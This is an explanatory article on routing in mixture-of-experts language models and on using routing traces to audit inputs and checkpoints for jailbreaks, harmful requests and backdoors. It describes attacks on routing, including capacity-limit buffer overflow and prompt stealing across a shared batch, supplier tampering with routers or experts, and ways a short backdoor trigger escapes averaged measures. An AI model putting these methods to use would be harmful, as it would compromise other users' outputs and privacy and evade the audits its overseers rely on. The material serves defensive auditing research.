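# Routing in mixture-of-experts models: what it can tell an auditor and how it can be attacked

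## How a router chooses experts, and who can see or influence the choice

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers hold many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. In a language model, each piece is a token (a word or part of a word). A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and selects which ones to use. A dense model has no router, and every token passes through all of its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Developers use the MoE design because it lets them add parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. For example, Mistral AI's open model Mixtral-8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, 2024).

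The router's choices form a compact record of which experts processed each token at each layer. An auditor might hope that this record looks different when an input is harmful, when someone has planted a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input), or when the model follows an objective that ordinary testing does not reveal. Attackers can also try to steer, overload or spy on the routing mechanism.

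Many of the largest open models use this design. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total for that model, with 49 billion active, a little under 5%. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a news report based on the developer's fact sheet, puts the active figure at about 52 billion. It reports that each token uses four of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The company opened the model as a preview on October 6, 2026, and has since released the weights (the file of learned parameters), which lets organisations run it on their own machines (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*). Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a smaller model with 119 billion parameters in total, which also has 128 experts with four active per token.

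### One layer, step by step

A large language model is a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention part, which adds information from other tokens in the text to each token's representation, and a feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. In an MoE layer, the experts replace the single feed-forward network. The router therefore receives a token representation, a list of numbers *h* that encodes the token and its context, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

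*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of operations. The router multiplies *h* by a matrix of learned numbers to get one raw score, called a router logit, for each expert. Under top-k routing, the router keeps the *k* experts with the highest logits and ignores the others. It then applies a softmax to the logits it kept, raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. This gives the gate weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each selected expert processes *h*, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight and adds the products together.

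Two further terms complete the output in many models. A shared expert processes every token whatever the router selects; vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running that model with the serving software vLLM, lists one such expert beside the four selected. A residual connection carries the original *h* around the experts and adds it back at the end. Leaving out the rescaling steps that real models insert between operations, the output *y* of the layer is

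*y* = *h* + *S*(*h*) + Σ *gᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(*h*)

where *S* is the shared expert, *Eᵢ* is expert number *i*, *gᵢ* is its gate weight, and the sum runs over the *k* selected experts only.

In a simplified example, a layer has four experts, *k* = 2 and no shared expert, and a token's representation has two numbers, *h* = (1, 1). (Real models use thousands.) The router has two learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies each by the corresponding number in *h* and adds the products.

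| Expert | Router's numbers | Router logit | Softmax over all four | Gate weight after top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 | not selected |
| 4 | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.03 | not selected |

Suppose expert 1 turns *h* into (4, 0) and expert 2 turns it into (0, 2). The weighted sum is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54). The residual connection adds (1, 1), giving (3.92, 1.54). This vector goes to the next layer, where a router with its own matrix repeats the procedure.

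Some implementations apply the softmax to all the logits before selection and then rescale the *k* selected values so that they add up to 1, which gives the same gate weights. Others skip the rescaling, and their gate weights in this example would be 0.61 and 0.22. Anyone comparing gate weights between models needs to know which kind of implementation produced them.

Selection also changes abruptly. If a slightly different sentence raised the logit of expert 3 from 0.5 to 1.1, expert 3 would replace expert 2, with a weight of 0.29. An auditor can tell how close the decision was from the logits, but not from a list of selected experts. The number of possible selections grows quickly as routers select more experts from a larger pool. Mixtral's routers select two experts from eight, which allows 28 different pairs per token and layer, whereas a router that selects four from 128 has about 10.7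 million possible sets.

The word "expert" suggests a specialist in law or chemistry. Training does not assign subjects to experts, but the selections do follow the content to some extent. Chen and colleagues recorded how often each expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model, handled tokens in different languages. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts tended to use overlapping sets of experts. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers and smaller near the beginning and end of the network. (They call an expert "shared" when no single language dominates its use, which has nothing to do with the always-active shared expert in the formula.)

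### When one user's text can change another user's answer

A server usually processes prompts from several users together, as a batch, to make better use of the hardware. In a dense model, the prompts in a batch do not interact. The same is true of top-k routing if each expert accepts every token the router assigns to it, which is called dropless serving. A token's router logits then depend only on the text it appears in and the model's weights. Rounding is a small exception, because processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch changes, and the resulting difference in the last digits can occasionally change which of two nearly tied experts the router chooses.

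Dropless serving has a cost. If most tokens in a batch go to one expert, that expert has a queue while the others stand idle, and the operator must reserve memory for the worst case. Many implementations therefore set an expert capacity, the largest number of tokens that an expert will process in one batch. Hayes and colleagues give the usual rule:

capacity = round(*k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*)

Here *B* is the number of prompts in the batch, *T* the number of tokens in each prompt, *n* the number of experts and *C* a slack factor. The test batch had eight prompts of 12 tokens each, or 96 tokens in total, and Mixtral assigned each token to two of its eight experts. If the resulting 192 assignments were spread evenly, each expert would get 24. With a slack factor of 1.6, each expert has room for 38 assignments.

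Once an expert is full, the system either sends further tokens to another expert or drops them, meaning that the full expert does not process them. A dropped token keeps the output of any other expert that accepted it, and the residual connection carries its representation to the next layer. That representation differs from what it would have been if the full expert had processed the token, so later routers may also select different experts.

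The order of processing determines which tokens lose their place. In the common scheme that Hayes and colleagues describe, the system goes through the batch from front to back and assigns every token to its top-scoring expert, then repeats the process for second choices and any later ones. If two prompts of two tokens each all score highest for the same expert, and that expert has room for only two tokens, the prompt at the front fills it and both tokens of the prompt behind are dropped. A prompt at the front is only partly protected, because the system handles every token's first choice before any token's second choice. Capacity limits thus make one user's output depend on another user's input. Mixtral's default implementation has no such limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one before their attack could work.

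Expert-choice routing makes a token's routing depend more closely on the other tokens in the batch. The router's scores form a grid with one row per token and one column per expert. Top-k routing picks the *k* highest scores in each row, whereas expert-choice routing picks the *K* highest in each column, so every expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) sets *K* = *B* × *L* × *γ* / *N*, where *B* is the number of prompts in the batch, *L* is the length of each prompt, *N* is the number of experts and *γ* is the average number of experts per token. With 96 tokens, eight experts and *γ* = 2, each expert processes 24 tokens.

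Letting each expert choose its tokens gives all experts an equal load by design, but several experts may take the same token while none takes another. If the selection runs across prompts, different users' tokens compete directly for places. Yona and colleagues exploited this competition to recover another user's prompt from a modified, two-layer version of Mixtral. An operator can remove the dependence between users by running the selection separately within each prompt.

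Load balancing is less of a concern. Developers commonly train the router with a penalty for uneven assignments so that no expert goes unused. The penalty's effect is fixed in the weights when training ends, so it passes nothing from one user to another unless the operator keeps adjusting the router during service.

Expert parallelism means that the operator places different experts on different processors. Very large models almost always have to be divided across processors in some way. For example, Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* states that Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, needs several accelerators (specialised AI processors). At each MoE layer, the system sends a token's representation to the processors that hold the experts chosen for it, then collects the results. An expert computes the same function wherever it is placed, so expert parallelism alone does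 not change anyone's answer. However, the layer cannot finish until its busiest processor does, so a user whose tokens go mostly to experts on one processor can slow everybody in the batch.

### Five positions

How much anyone can learn from routing, or do to it, depends on where they stand.

| Position | Can observe | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Answers, response times and, with some services, the probabilities of output tokens | Their own prompt, and through it their own routing |
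| User in the same batch as a target | Answers to their own prompts, and response times | Their own prompts and, where tokens compete for places, which of the target's tokens an expert processes |
| Supplier of weights | The whole model before release, but no user traffic | The router and the experts, for everyone who installs the weights |
| Someone with access to the serving machine | Anything from processor load to full routing traces, depending on privileges | Anything from nothing to the running model |
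| Operator or auditor | Router logits, selected experts and gate weights | Capacity, batch order and the set of available experts, if they control the service |

An ordinary user of a closed service never sees a routing trace, the record of which experts the router selected for each token at each layer. If the weights are open, as with Mistral Large 4, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, submit a prompt and record every selection. If the public service uses the same weights and drops no tokens, the private copy will route tokens in nearly the same way.

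An attacker cannot easily share a batch with a victim, because the scheduling software normally decides which prompts are batched together. Hayes and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled the other seven prompts in a batch of eight, kept the target prompt last and could read the model's output scores. Yona and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the placement of prompts and could repeatedly resubmit their own prompts alongside the victim's. They call these assumptions strong and leave open whether an attacker could influence a real scheduler, for instance through timing. The practical risk for an operator depends on how closely the serving system lets outsiders approach these conditions.

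Anyone who supplies a model's weights can tamper with the model before anyone else can, and needs no access afterwards. Suppliers include the original developer and anyone who downloads an open model, trains it further and publishes the result. A supplier can change the router so that it sends certain inputs to chosen experts, or change only what the experts compute. A routing trace may show a change to the router, but tampering confined to an expert may leave the selections at that layer unchanged.

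People with access to the serving machine range from another customer whose program runs on the same hardware to an administrator with full control. With expert parallelism, an observer who cannot read a prompt may still see which processors are busy and how much data moves between them, both of which depend on the routing.

Operators can directly control which experts the router is able to choose. Chen and colleagues masked experts by replacing their logits with −1,000,000,000, so that the router never selected them. (In the four-expert example, masking expert 1 would leave experts 2 and 3 with weights of 0.62 and 0.38.) They masked the experts that mainly handled Swahili and then gave the model mathematics problems in Swahili. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% when they masked these experts in early layers, but only to 48.0% when they did so in middle layers. Unless the operator grants an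 outside auditor access to the running model, the auditor can work only with the traces the operator provides.

### Auditing an input and auditing a checkpoint

An auditor can use routing traces for two kinds of audit. In an input audit, the auditor checks whether one input to a given model is suspicious by comparing its routing with that of inputs already known to be ordinary. The model's weights stay fixed. The choice of ordinary inputs matters a great deal. Given what Chen and colleagues found about languages, a comparison set drawn only from English text could make a harmless question in Swahili look suspicious.

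In a checkpoint audit, the auditor tests whether someone has tampered with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. The auditor chooses inputs and runs them through the model, ideally alongside an earlier copy that they trust. A backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, which the auditor does not know, so a compromised model may route thousands of ordinary prompts normally.

A company that installs Mistral Large 4 from a republished copy would want to run the checkpoint audit once, before putting the model into service, and input audits for as long as the model runs. The checkpoint audit comes first because, if the weights were already compromised, the company would collect its examples of ordinary routing from a tampered model, and any routing that the tampering had altered on everyday text would be counted as normal.

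## Recording routing and choosing what to measure

For either kind of audit, the auditor first has to decide what the serving software should record while the model runs. The record can range from a list of expert numbers to every router logit at every layer. To recover anything left out, the auditor has to run the same text through the same model again.

### What to record

The smallest useful record is a routing trace without scores. The auditor can add the gate weights, or keep all the router logits to see how close the other experts came to being selected. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this distance the routing margin, which is an expert's logit minus the logit it must exceed to enter the top *k*. In the four-expert example above, expert 3's margin was 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

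More detail takes more storage. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 MoE layers, selects eight of 128 experts in each, and represents a token by a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. With one byte for an expert's number and two bytes for any other value, the records come to roughly these sizes:

| Record | Values per token | Size for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selected experts | 384 | 0.4 MB |
| Selected experts and gate weights | 768 | 1.2 MB |
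| All router logits | 6,144 | 12 MB |
| Hidden states at every layer | 98,304 | 197 MB |

All of these records need protection, because even a routing trace can reveal the text that produced it.

A routing trace does not show what an expert did with a token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero. To find texts where an expert matters, they multiply its gate weight by the length of its output vector. An auditor who wants this product has to record it separately from the routing trace.

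Expert 7 in layer 3 and expert 7 in layer 4 are different networks, so the auditor has to calculate frequencies and other measures for each layer before combining the results. The auditor can leave out shared experts, since every token uses them. If storage allows, the safest approach is to record all layers, pick the informative ones using one set of prompts, and report results on another. An auditor who tries every layer of a 48-layer model and reports the best result on the same prompts will overstate how well the method works.

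The record should also keep the tokens in order and mark whether each belongs to the user's text, the fixed formatting around it or the model's answer. Formatting tokens are the same in every prompt, so including them makes prompts look more alike than they are. Some studies measure routing only at the last token of the prompt, whose representation can draw on all the earlier text through attention. This gives one measurement per prompt, but a brief change in the middle of the text may barely affect it.

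### Six measures and what they leave out

An expert's **selection frequency** is the fraction of tokens for which the router selected it. Because the router selects *k* experts per token, the frequencies in a layer add up to *k*, and dividing them by *k* gives shares that add up to 1. Selection frequency counts a selection with a gate weight of 0.9 the same as one with a gate weight of 0.1. Averaging the gate weights avoids this, but neither measure shows where in the text an expert was active.

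**Risk difference**, a term from medical statistics, is an expert's selection frequency in one group of prompts minus its frequency in another. A rise from 1% to 6% gives the same risk difference as a rise from 50% to 55%, although the first is a sixfold increase. Chance findings are a more serious problem because there are so many comparisons. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 6,144 combinations of layer and expert. If chance produces a difference of a given size once in 1,000 comparisons, about six experts will show it even when the two groups do not really differ. The auditor can find out how large chance differences are by shuffling the group labels and repeating the calculation.

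**Routing entropy** measures how evenly routing spreads over the experts. For *n* experts with shares *p₁* to *pₙ*, it is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Dividing *H* by ln *n* gives the normalised entropy, which is 0 when one expert receives everything and 1 when all receive the same share. Entropy does not depend on which experts receive which shares. Its value can differ between a single token and a whole text. For example, a router that gives all its weight to one expert for each token, but to a different expert each time, has an entropy of 0 at every token and a high entropy over the text.

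**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares two sets of shares, *p* and *q*, through their midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two routing distributions is 0 when they are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they have no expert in common. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The divergence is a single number, so it does not show which experts were used more or less.

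**Top-k overlap** compares two lists of selected or most-used experts. It is usually calculated as the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of eight differ by one expert, the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78, even if the two swapped experts were nearly tied. The calculation does not include the experts' weights.

A **linear probe** on router logits is a simple classifier that multiplies each logit by a learned number, adds up the results and uses the total to choose a label. It can combine small differences across many experts that would be missed by checking one expert at a time. Training it requires labelled examples, which the auditor doesn't have for an unknown backdoor. The probe may also learn other differences between the labelled groups, such as topic or wording. Subtracting each token's average logit from all its logits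 beforehand is useful, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the selection nor the gate weights.

Suppose a layer's four experts have shares of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) on ordinary prompts and (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) on the prompts under examination. Expert 1's share falls by ten percentage points and expert 4's rises by ten.

- The entropies are 1.280 and 1.366. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.386, gives normalised entropies of about 0.92 and 0.99, so routing has become more even.
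- The midpoint is (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15). The two sums in the divergence formula are 0.0129 and 0.0113, and their average is about 0.012 nats.
- Experts 1 and 2 are the two most used in both cases, so the top-2 overlap is 1 and shows no change at all.

If the examined prompts had instead reversed the shares to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the entropy would still have been 0.92, but the divergence would have been 0.106 nats.

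Whether a difference of 0.012 nats is meaningful depends on how much text the auditor has. If each set of shares comes from *N* independent selections among *n* experts, two samples from identical routing will differ by about (*n* − 1)/(4*N*) nats on average. With four experts, this average is 0.012 when each sample has 62 selections. With 128 experts, each sample needs about 2,600 selections for the same average. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar routing, so in practice the auditor needs more selections than this.

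### What averaging hides

Most of these measures average over tokens, which can hide a short event. For example, a router might give 998 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens the ordinary shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and send the other two entirely to expert 4. At those two tokens, the divergence from ordinary routing is about 0.53 nats, not far below the maximum. Averaged over the prompt, the shares are (0.3992, 0.2994, 0.1996, 0.1018), so expert 4's share rises by only 0.18 percentage points and the divergence is about 0.0000045 nats, far too small to distinguish from chance. The change in an expert's share is proportional to the fraction of tokens affected, whereas the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that fraction.

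An auditor looking for a short trigger can score each token, or each short stretch of text, and keep the highest score. But a longer prompt is more likely to produce a high score by chance. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the alarm threshold, and tokens are independent, about 63% of ordinary 1,000-token prompts will set off an alarm. The auditor therefore has to set the threshold using ordinary prompts of similar length.

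Averaging helps when the property of interest spans the whole passage. The best evidence comes from an experiment that also shows how much information router logits contain.

### Router logits compared with hidden states

The router computes its logits from a token's hidden state, so they can contain only information that is already in that state. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router reduces the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state to 128 logits. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) measured how much of one kind of information the logits retain in *Routes of Reasoning*.

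The model worked through 330 mathematics problems, and its written reasoning was divided into 78,955 sentences and clauses. Another language model, GPT-5.5, labelled each one as planning, deriving a new result, restating, recalling a fact, checking earlier work or concluding. Linear probes then predicted the label from a single token. They were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Always predicting the most common label scores 0.096.

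| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router logits, nine neighbouring layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

One router layer scored five points below the best hidden layer, and nine router layers together matched it. In the control (last row), hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed to the same size as the router logits, did no better than the logits.

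Averaging the best router layer's logits over each sentence or clause, typically about 16 tokens, raised the score from 0.608 to 0.708. Taking the highest value of each logit instead gave 0.682. The probes also picked up more than vocabulary. When both could use the neighbouring sentences, a probe on router logits scored 0.709 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.566.

In a further test, a probe received only how often each expert was active in four layers, not the full logits. It scored 0.701 on new text from its training dataset. The test covered a wider range of subjects than the first experiment, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but lists of selected experts evidently retain much of the information. On datasets the probe had not seen, its score fell to 0.561.

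These results cover one model, and the labels come from a single language model and were not checked against human judgement. The behaviours are also common and visible in the text. A behaviour that somebody has tried to conceal, or that appears once in a million prompts, could be much harder to detect.

*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a much weaker signal in router logits than in expert outputs. The study tested OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that selects eight of 64 experts per layer, on 240 pairs of sentences, each pairing one with moral content and one neutral. Linear probes could distinguish the two kinds of sentence from the outputs of almost every expert, averaging 93% accuracy at the best layer. The router barely separated them, and the largest difference in average routing probability for any expert was 1.8 percentage points.

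The study calls this preference negligible, but that may understate it. With 64 experts, each receives 1.6% of the routing probability on average, so a change of 1.8 percentage points could be large for a single expert. The study also examined each expert separately, though small differences across many experts could add up to a usable signal. It averaged the hidden states over each sentence before applying the router, whereas the model routes each token separately.

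Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise at different points and recorded the level at which a probe on the layer's combined output fell below 60% accuracy. The average threshold was a standard deviation of about 9.6 for noise on the router logits, 1.8 on the individual experts' outputs and 0.6 on the combined output. In half the layers, accuracy stayed at or above 60% even at the highest logit noise tested, 10, and these layers count as 10 in the average. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the fragility of the combined output to its small scale, on average 74 times below that of a comparable dense model, and concludes that routing is stable under noise.

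The experiment does not support the conclusion about routing, because it did not measure whether the router selected the same experts. The logits vary by only about 0.5, so noise of 10 would make the selection close to random. The probe probably still worked because nearly every expert's output carries moral content, so it mattered little which experts the router picked. An auditor cannot take this result as evidence that a routing trace is robust to small disturbances.

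### Why a single expert is hard to read

If each expert had a single subject, an auditor could name the subjects and watch for the dangerous ones. Lasy and colleagues tested whether this is so using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable pattern in the text. For each expert, they took the 20 features that contributed most to its selection. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

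An expert's 20 features are somewhat related, but far from forming one subject. They fell into an average of 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Features on a single subject would fall into one group, and random sorting would give about 16.6. One expert responded to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. When Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of text through gpt-oss-20b, most experts received tokens from each collection roughly in proportion to its size.

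Herbst and colleagues agree that experts do not cover broad subjects such as biology, but argue that many have a narrow, describable task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. According to Lasy and colleagues, descriptions of this kind predicted expert activity with an F1 above 0.8 for most experts in the original study, but in their own, stricter test the F1 averaged only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. The figures are not directly comparable. Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67 in the original test, where half the examples were positive and came from each expert's strongest activity, but only 0.26 in the stricter test, where 15% were positive.

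Both accounts may be partly right, since an expert's output can be strongest on one task even if the expert also processes many other kinds of token. A routing trace records every selection of an expert, so it is closer to what Lasy and colleagues studied. Their own descriptions, which list several patterns per expert, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. These scores are better than those of the alternatives they tried, but the descriptions are too unreliable for an auditor to treat a single selection as a sign of a particular subject.

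A second complication is that some experts are heavily used whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, through three models and grouped the subjects into nine domains. At each layer, they ranked the experts by average gate weight in every domain, then identified a "standing committee", a small group that ranked high in nearly all domains with little variation. The committee had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the total gate weight. That maximum went to four of the 64 experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The lists of top experts in different domains had an average overlap of about 0.87 in all three models.

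The concentration varies a lot between layers. The committee received more than half the weight in 10 of 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 5 of 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but in OLMoE it never received more than 44%. By default, the study measured routing only at the last token. In a multiple-choice test, that token may belong to a fixed answer format, which would make routing look similar across subjects. Measuring only the last token could also explain why the concentration appears despite training penalties for uneven load, since those penalties apply to all tokens together.

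To see whether the test format was responsible, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages. They again found small committees of experts with a large share of the weight, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers for which they list both results, only 8 of the 32 committee members found with MMLU reappear with web text.

### Choosing a baseline

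The auditor compares everything else with a baseline of ordinary prompts. Equal use of all experts is a poor substitute for this baseline, because ordinary routing can be very uneven. A public benchmark is also a risky source, because the committee of experts changed considerably between MMLU and web text. The prompts should come from the service's own traffic or closely resemble it in language, format and length. They should also match the examined prompts in topic, because a difference in topic can otherwise be mistaken for a sign of danger.

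Since one expert serves many unrelated purposes, the auditor should compare all the experts' shares at each layer, or the full logits. If one expert stands out, the auditor should read the tokens the router sent to it before drawing a conclusion.

Dominant experts make most prompts look alike, so a prompt can overlap heavily with the baseline and still be routed unusually. Their ordinary fluctuations can also hide changes in rarely used experts. One remedy is to divide each expert's change by its usual variation between ordinary prompts. For example, a rise from 40% to 43% is unremarkable in an expert whose share typically varies by five points, but a rise from 0.1% to 1% is nine times the usual variation in an expert whose share typically varies by 0.1 points.

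The auditor should set aside some of the ordinary prompts and compare them with the rest, using the same layers, token positions and averaging as in the audit. The scores show how much ordinary prompts differ from one another. If the alarm threshold is the score that 1% of these prompts exceed, the auditor should expect about 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 100,000 ordinary prompts daily.

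## Checking whether routing flags harmful or unusual inputs

A detector with a low false-positive rate flags few ordinary inputs, but it is of little use unless it also catches the inputs the auditor wants to find. Some of these are harmful requests, which the model should refuse and which are often written in everyday language. Others are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text or images the model was trained on or normally receives, and most of those are harmless. A detector may catch one kind and miss the other, so it needs a separate test for each.

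### Why topic gets in the way

Collections of harmful prompts tend to cluster around a few subjects, such as weapons, drugs and hacking. Suppose an auditor compares one such collection with everyday requests for recipes, travel advice and poems, and 80% of the harmful prompts but only 10% of the harmless ones are technical. A detector that flags every technical prompt would catch 80% of the harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 10%. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (counting ties as half), would be 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

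This detector recognises subject matter, not harm. On a chemistry department's help service, where perhaps 90% of the harmless prompts are technical, it would flag all of those technical prompts. It would also miss a request for help blackmailing a colleague. Topic is a confounder, a difference between the two groups that can produce the result by itself. Routing is especially prone to this problem because the router's choice of experts depends on the content and language of the text.

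Testing the detector on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts exposes the mistake. One prompt might be a request for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and the other a request for help getting back into one's own. Both are technical, so the detector flags both, and its AUROC over many such pairs falls to 0.5.

### A matched-pair test

The auditor can build the whole test around such pairs.

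1. For each harmful prompt, write a harmless one on the same topic, with the same language, sentence structure and approximate length. Then write a second harmless version that changes about as many words. The difference between the two harmless versions shows how much routing moves when only the wording changes.
2. Run every prompt through the same model with the same formatting, and compare routing within each pair. The topic is the same on both sides, so its effect largely cancels out. Check for chance differences by shuffling the labels as before, but only within pairs.
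3. Hold out whole topics. For example, train the detector on prompts about fraud and drugs, set its threshold on prompts about hacking and test it on prompts about weapons, then rotate the topics. A random split would put near-copies of the same request in the training and test sets.
4. Choose a false-positive rate in advance and set the threshold that gives this rate on harmless prompts. Report the share of harmful prompts caught on the held-out topics, and the false-positive rate actually reached there. Do this once with the harmless halves of the pairs and once with ordinary traffic from the service.
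5. Repeat the test with a linear probe on hidden states and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. If word frequencies do just as well, the auditor does not need routing.

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC alone, because AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that no service could use. Suppose a service receives 100,000 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful ones a day, and the detector catches 80 of the harmful ones. About 7% of its alarms are real if it also flags 1% of the ordinary prompts, but fewer than 1% are real if it flags 10% of them.

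Showing that a false-alarm rate is low also takes many harmless prompts. If 300 of them produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no false alarms.

### Jailbreaks change the most-used experts

The main positive evidence for text concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded or reframed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared three groups of prompts. The first contained plain harmful requests from existing test sets, sampled evenly across categories such as fraud and illegal activities. The second contained jailbreak versions of those requests, made by paraphrasing them, altering them adversarially or placing them in a new context. The third contained harmless requests from two public moderation datasets.

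Lai and colleagues counted how often each expert was active in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, deepseek-moe-16b-chat and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They drew several samples from each group of prompts, listed the most-used experts in each sample and kept only the experts that appeared on every list. This reduces the risk that one unusual sample determines the result.

The most-used experts changed between the plain harmful requests and their jailbreak versions. In Mixtral, the jailbreaks also made the top experts' selection frequencies more uneven. Lai and colleagues call the shift "notable", but their charts of the top experts in each group do not show how reliably it would identify a single prompt.

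However, routing on plain harmful requests resembled routing on harmless ones, so a detector based on the jailbreak shift would probably miss a harmful request stated plainly.

The shift in routing is unlikely to come from topic, since every jailbreak began as a request in the first group. It more likely comes from wording, because a jailbreak may wrap a short request in long instructions or a fictional setting. The model's answers may also contribute. The counts include tokens the model generated, and a model tends to refuse the plain request but answer the jailbreak, so the comparison is partly between refusals and full answers.

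A fourth group, harmless requests in the same jailbreak framing, would help separate these explanations. If those prompts produced the same shift, the detector would be responding to the framing. Such a detector might still be useful to an operator, but it could also flag people who write fiction or role-play with the model.

Lai and colleagues label an expert as one that identifies harmful content if it ranks high for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. Their definition does not exclude experts that also rank high for harmless requests, so an expert that is busy on all kinds of text would qualify. They check the label with linear probes on the experts' outputs, which a routing trace does not contain. (They also disable experts to see whether refusals change, which is a question about control and not detection.)

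### Changing the answer or the intent but not the topic

In *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments that compared the effect of topic on routing with the effects of refusal and harmful intent. For each pair of texts, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the routing weights at each token position and layer, then averaged the results. They also counted how many of their eight most-used experts the two texts shared.

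The first experiment used a harmful prompt with two prewritten answers, one refusing and one complying. It fed each answer to the model token by token (teacher forcing) and recorded the routing for each answer token. The control compared the routing for two refusals, each responding to a different harmful prompt.

| Model | Divergence: refusal and compliance, same prompt | Divergence: two refusals, different prompts | Shared top-8 experts: refusal and compliance | Shared top-8 experts: two refusals |
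|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0434 | 0.2466 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0135 | 0.3491 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0054 | 0.0309 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the prompt produced a routing divergence about 6 to 26 times as large as changing the answer from refusal to compliance did. The shift in *SAFEX* is therefore more likely to come from the wording of jailbreaks than from the model's compliance, at least for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in both studies.

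The size of the gap is surprising, though. Models often refuse with the same few opening phrases, as Zhang and colleagues note, whereas a refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first word. One might therefore expect two refusals to be more similar than a refusal and a compliant answer when compared by token position. The two measures are also inconsistent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the number of shared experts falls only from 7.18 to 6.71 while the divergence rises 26-fold. Another group should repeat the experiment before an auditor relies on the exact ratios.

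The divergences are also averages over tokens, so they do not rule out a brief routing signal when the model begins to refuse.

The second experiment used harmless coding and translation prompts. Zhang and colleagues placed a fixed prefix before each prompt to induce a refusal-style answer. They compared routing with and without the prefix, then compared routing between the two tasks with the prefix in place. For the third experiment, they rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones on the same topic. For example, they changed a request to hack a government database into a request to protect it.

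| Comparison | Divergence | Shared top-8 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts, with and without the refusal prefix | 0.0098 | 7.04 |
| Translation prompts, with and without the refusal prefix | 0.0346 | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation prompts, both with the prefix | 0.3379 | 2.93 |
| Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites | 0.1006 | not reported |
| Random pairs of harmful prompts | 0.2362 | not reported |
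| Random pairs of harmless prompts | 0.2282 | not reported |

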